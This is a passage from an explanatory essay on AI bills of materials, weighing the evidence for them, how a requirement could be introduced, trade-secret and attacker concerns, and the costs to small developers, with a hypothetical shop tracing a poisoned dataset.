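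Most of the available figures are counts of tools and rules. Friedman and Leiserson cite more than 24 products that signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and a vendor's list of 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs. For AI bills of materials, they know of at least two open-source generators, several commercial services, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. They also cite a working group from CISA's SBOM community that has written use cases for AI, which describe what defenders would like to do. Their memo includes no survey of how many organisations produce AI bills of materials or have ever searched one.

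Claims about benefits have even less evidence behind them. A summary from the podcast On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli says SBOMs save companies "hundreds of hours" on risk analysis and response, but describes no measurement. Friedman told the security company Delinea that organisations with a collection of SBOMs could find the Log4j library with a morning of scripting, while others spent two weeks searching. This is plausible, because searching records is much faster than inspecting machines, but it is an anecdote from an advocate and concerns a software library with a well-known name. Nobody appears to have timed two comparable teams tracing a poisoned dataset, one with AI bills of materials and one without.

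### Whether to start with the standard or the requirement

Suppliers don't produce AI bills of materials because customers don't ask for them, and customers don't ask because there is little to ask for. Friedman and Leiserson compare two ways to break this cycle. In the supply-led approach, developers, buyers and governments first agree on a short list of fields, and toolmakers then build tools to support it. But without a deadline or a paying customer, the discussion could drag on without practical results.

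In the demand-led approach, governments and large buyers put a requirement in contracts now. If each buyer defines an AI bill of materials differently, suppliers have to prepare the same facts in several forms and may oppose the idea. A buyer can avoid this by requiring only that the supplier keep an inventory and be able to answer questions from it. Both parts have precedents. The payment card industry requires companies to keep an inventory of certain software components, and a US law passed in 2022 requires government contractors to certify that they do not use chips from three Chinese companies.

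The shop might benefit more from a right to answers than from a document. Its contract with the hosted model's provider could require the provider to answer within five days when the shop asks, "Did you train this model on any of these recalled copies?" The provider would not have to reveal the rest of its training data. The shop would have to trust the answer, although a false one could be a breach of contract. A small shop would struggle to get a large provider to accept such a term, which is one reason the memo relies on government buyers.

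Friedman and Leiserson recommend pursuing both approaches together. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to set the minimum fields and another 180 to require them in contracts. Even if a legislature had passed it on the day the memo appeared, contracts might not have included the requirement until mid-2028.

The memo does not treat the G7 list as the agreed minimum, because the list is voluntary and some of its elements are too open-ended to record consistently. "These aren't the minimum elements," Friedman said in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. Two makers of AI bill of materials generators were more positive, though both had concerns. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats said the list covered 80 to 90% of what was needed but did not deal adequately with running systems. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried about how easily organisations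 could implement it.

### Systems that change faster than their records

An AI application can change daily. Its provider may update the hosted model, and an agent may choose its tools only when it starts a task. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI bill of materials shows what a system was built from but cannot capture its state at a particular moment.

A dated record keeps some of its value after the system changes. The shop's February record helped staff rule out the base model as the source of the problem and find a safe earlier version of their own model. An old record is misleading only if someone takes it to describe the current system. Staff need logs to answer questions about recent activity, such as which tools an agent called this morning.

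Trent raises a more difficult problem. A coding assistant can copy a flawed function from an open-source library and reword it, leaving no package name for an SBOM generator to find. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that speakers at a Prague conference considered the Act's SBOM checks already obsolete because of generative AI. That goes too far, since AI-written applications still use ordinary packages, and the poisoned LiteLLM releases were ordinary packages. Friedman notes that older tools looked for copied snippets and language models could look for code with a similar structure. He knew of commercial products working on this but was not sure that any open-source SBOM tool could do it.

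### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the origin and lineage of data will often be missing for the most widely used models. They propose keeping the fields and marking them as "known unknowns", so that a buyer can see what is missing and perhaps choose another supplier. This is better than leaving the fields out, but it does not help a defender who needs the missing information during a recall. A right to ask specific questions would help more, as would a published hash that an auditor could later check against the data.

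Critics also worry that attackers could use a parts list to choose which flaws to try. Attackers can already find vulnerable gateways by scanning, and an open-source program's dependencies are already public. The concern is stronger for private systems, and it may be stronger for AI than for ordinary software. If the shop announced that it retrained its model every quarter on a particular public dataset, an attacker would know where to plant poisoned questions. The shop can reduce this risk by sharing the list only with customers and regulators who need it, which the Cyber Resilience Act allows.

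### No common names for faulty models

The shop could search its SBOMs for the poisoned LiteLLM versions because the public database OSV listed them. No comparable database of backdoored weights or poisoned datasets is in general use. Friedman and Leiserson warn that model names are not unique, one model may have several identifiers, and some datasets change too often for ordinary version numbers. In the June interview, Friedman repeated a colleague's description of much AI metadata as "metadata poetry".

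Hashes solve part of this problem, because two organisations can identify a file by the same hash even if they name it differently. But a fine-tuned copy has a new hash, so defenders also need lineage to find it. Somebody must also identify the faulty files precisely, as the dataset's publisher did in the shop's recall. Agreeing on how to announce a faulty model or dataset may therefore be as useful as adding more fields to the record.

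### Records that nobody queries

A buyer can demand an SBOM and then never use it. Friedman largely agrees that this happens, and blames security vendors for not building SBOM data into the tools that staff already use. He argues that SBOMs are still worth having because a company has to find out what is in its product before it can write one. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets regulators collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to see how much Europe depends on particular components.

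Neither use would have helped the shop on the day of the recall. It needed its records in a system that checks them automatically whenever a new warning appears. Before paying for more detailed records, a buyer could test this by picking a component at random and timing how long staff take to find every application that contains it.

### The cost to small developers

Writing and updating records takes time, and an individual who shares a model for free has little reason to do it. Even toolmakers find the standards demanding. Bressers said the small team behind Syft, an open-source SBOM scanner, had to write much of an SPDX 3 library itself because none existed in the programming language it used.

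The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise, and provides for a simplified documentation form for small companies. Small companies also face no fine for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. A company that builds an unpaid developer's component into a product must check the component itself. This is fairer than making the developer do it, though the company may respond by sending the developer a questionnaire.

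Friedman and Leiserson would limit the minimum to facts that a supplier can readily obtain, preferably automatically. That should keep costs down, but they don't estimate the cost of producing a record. A small developer could start with the base model's exact version, the datasets used for fine-tuning and the hashes of the files, which are easy to save during training but hard to reconstruct later.
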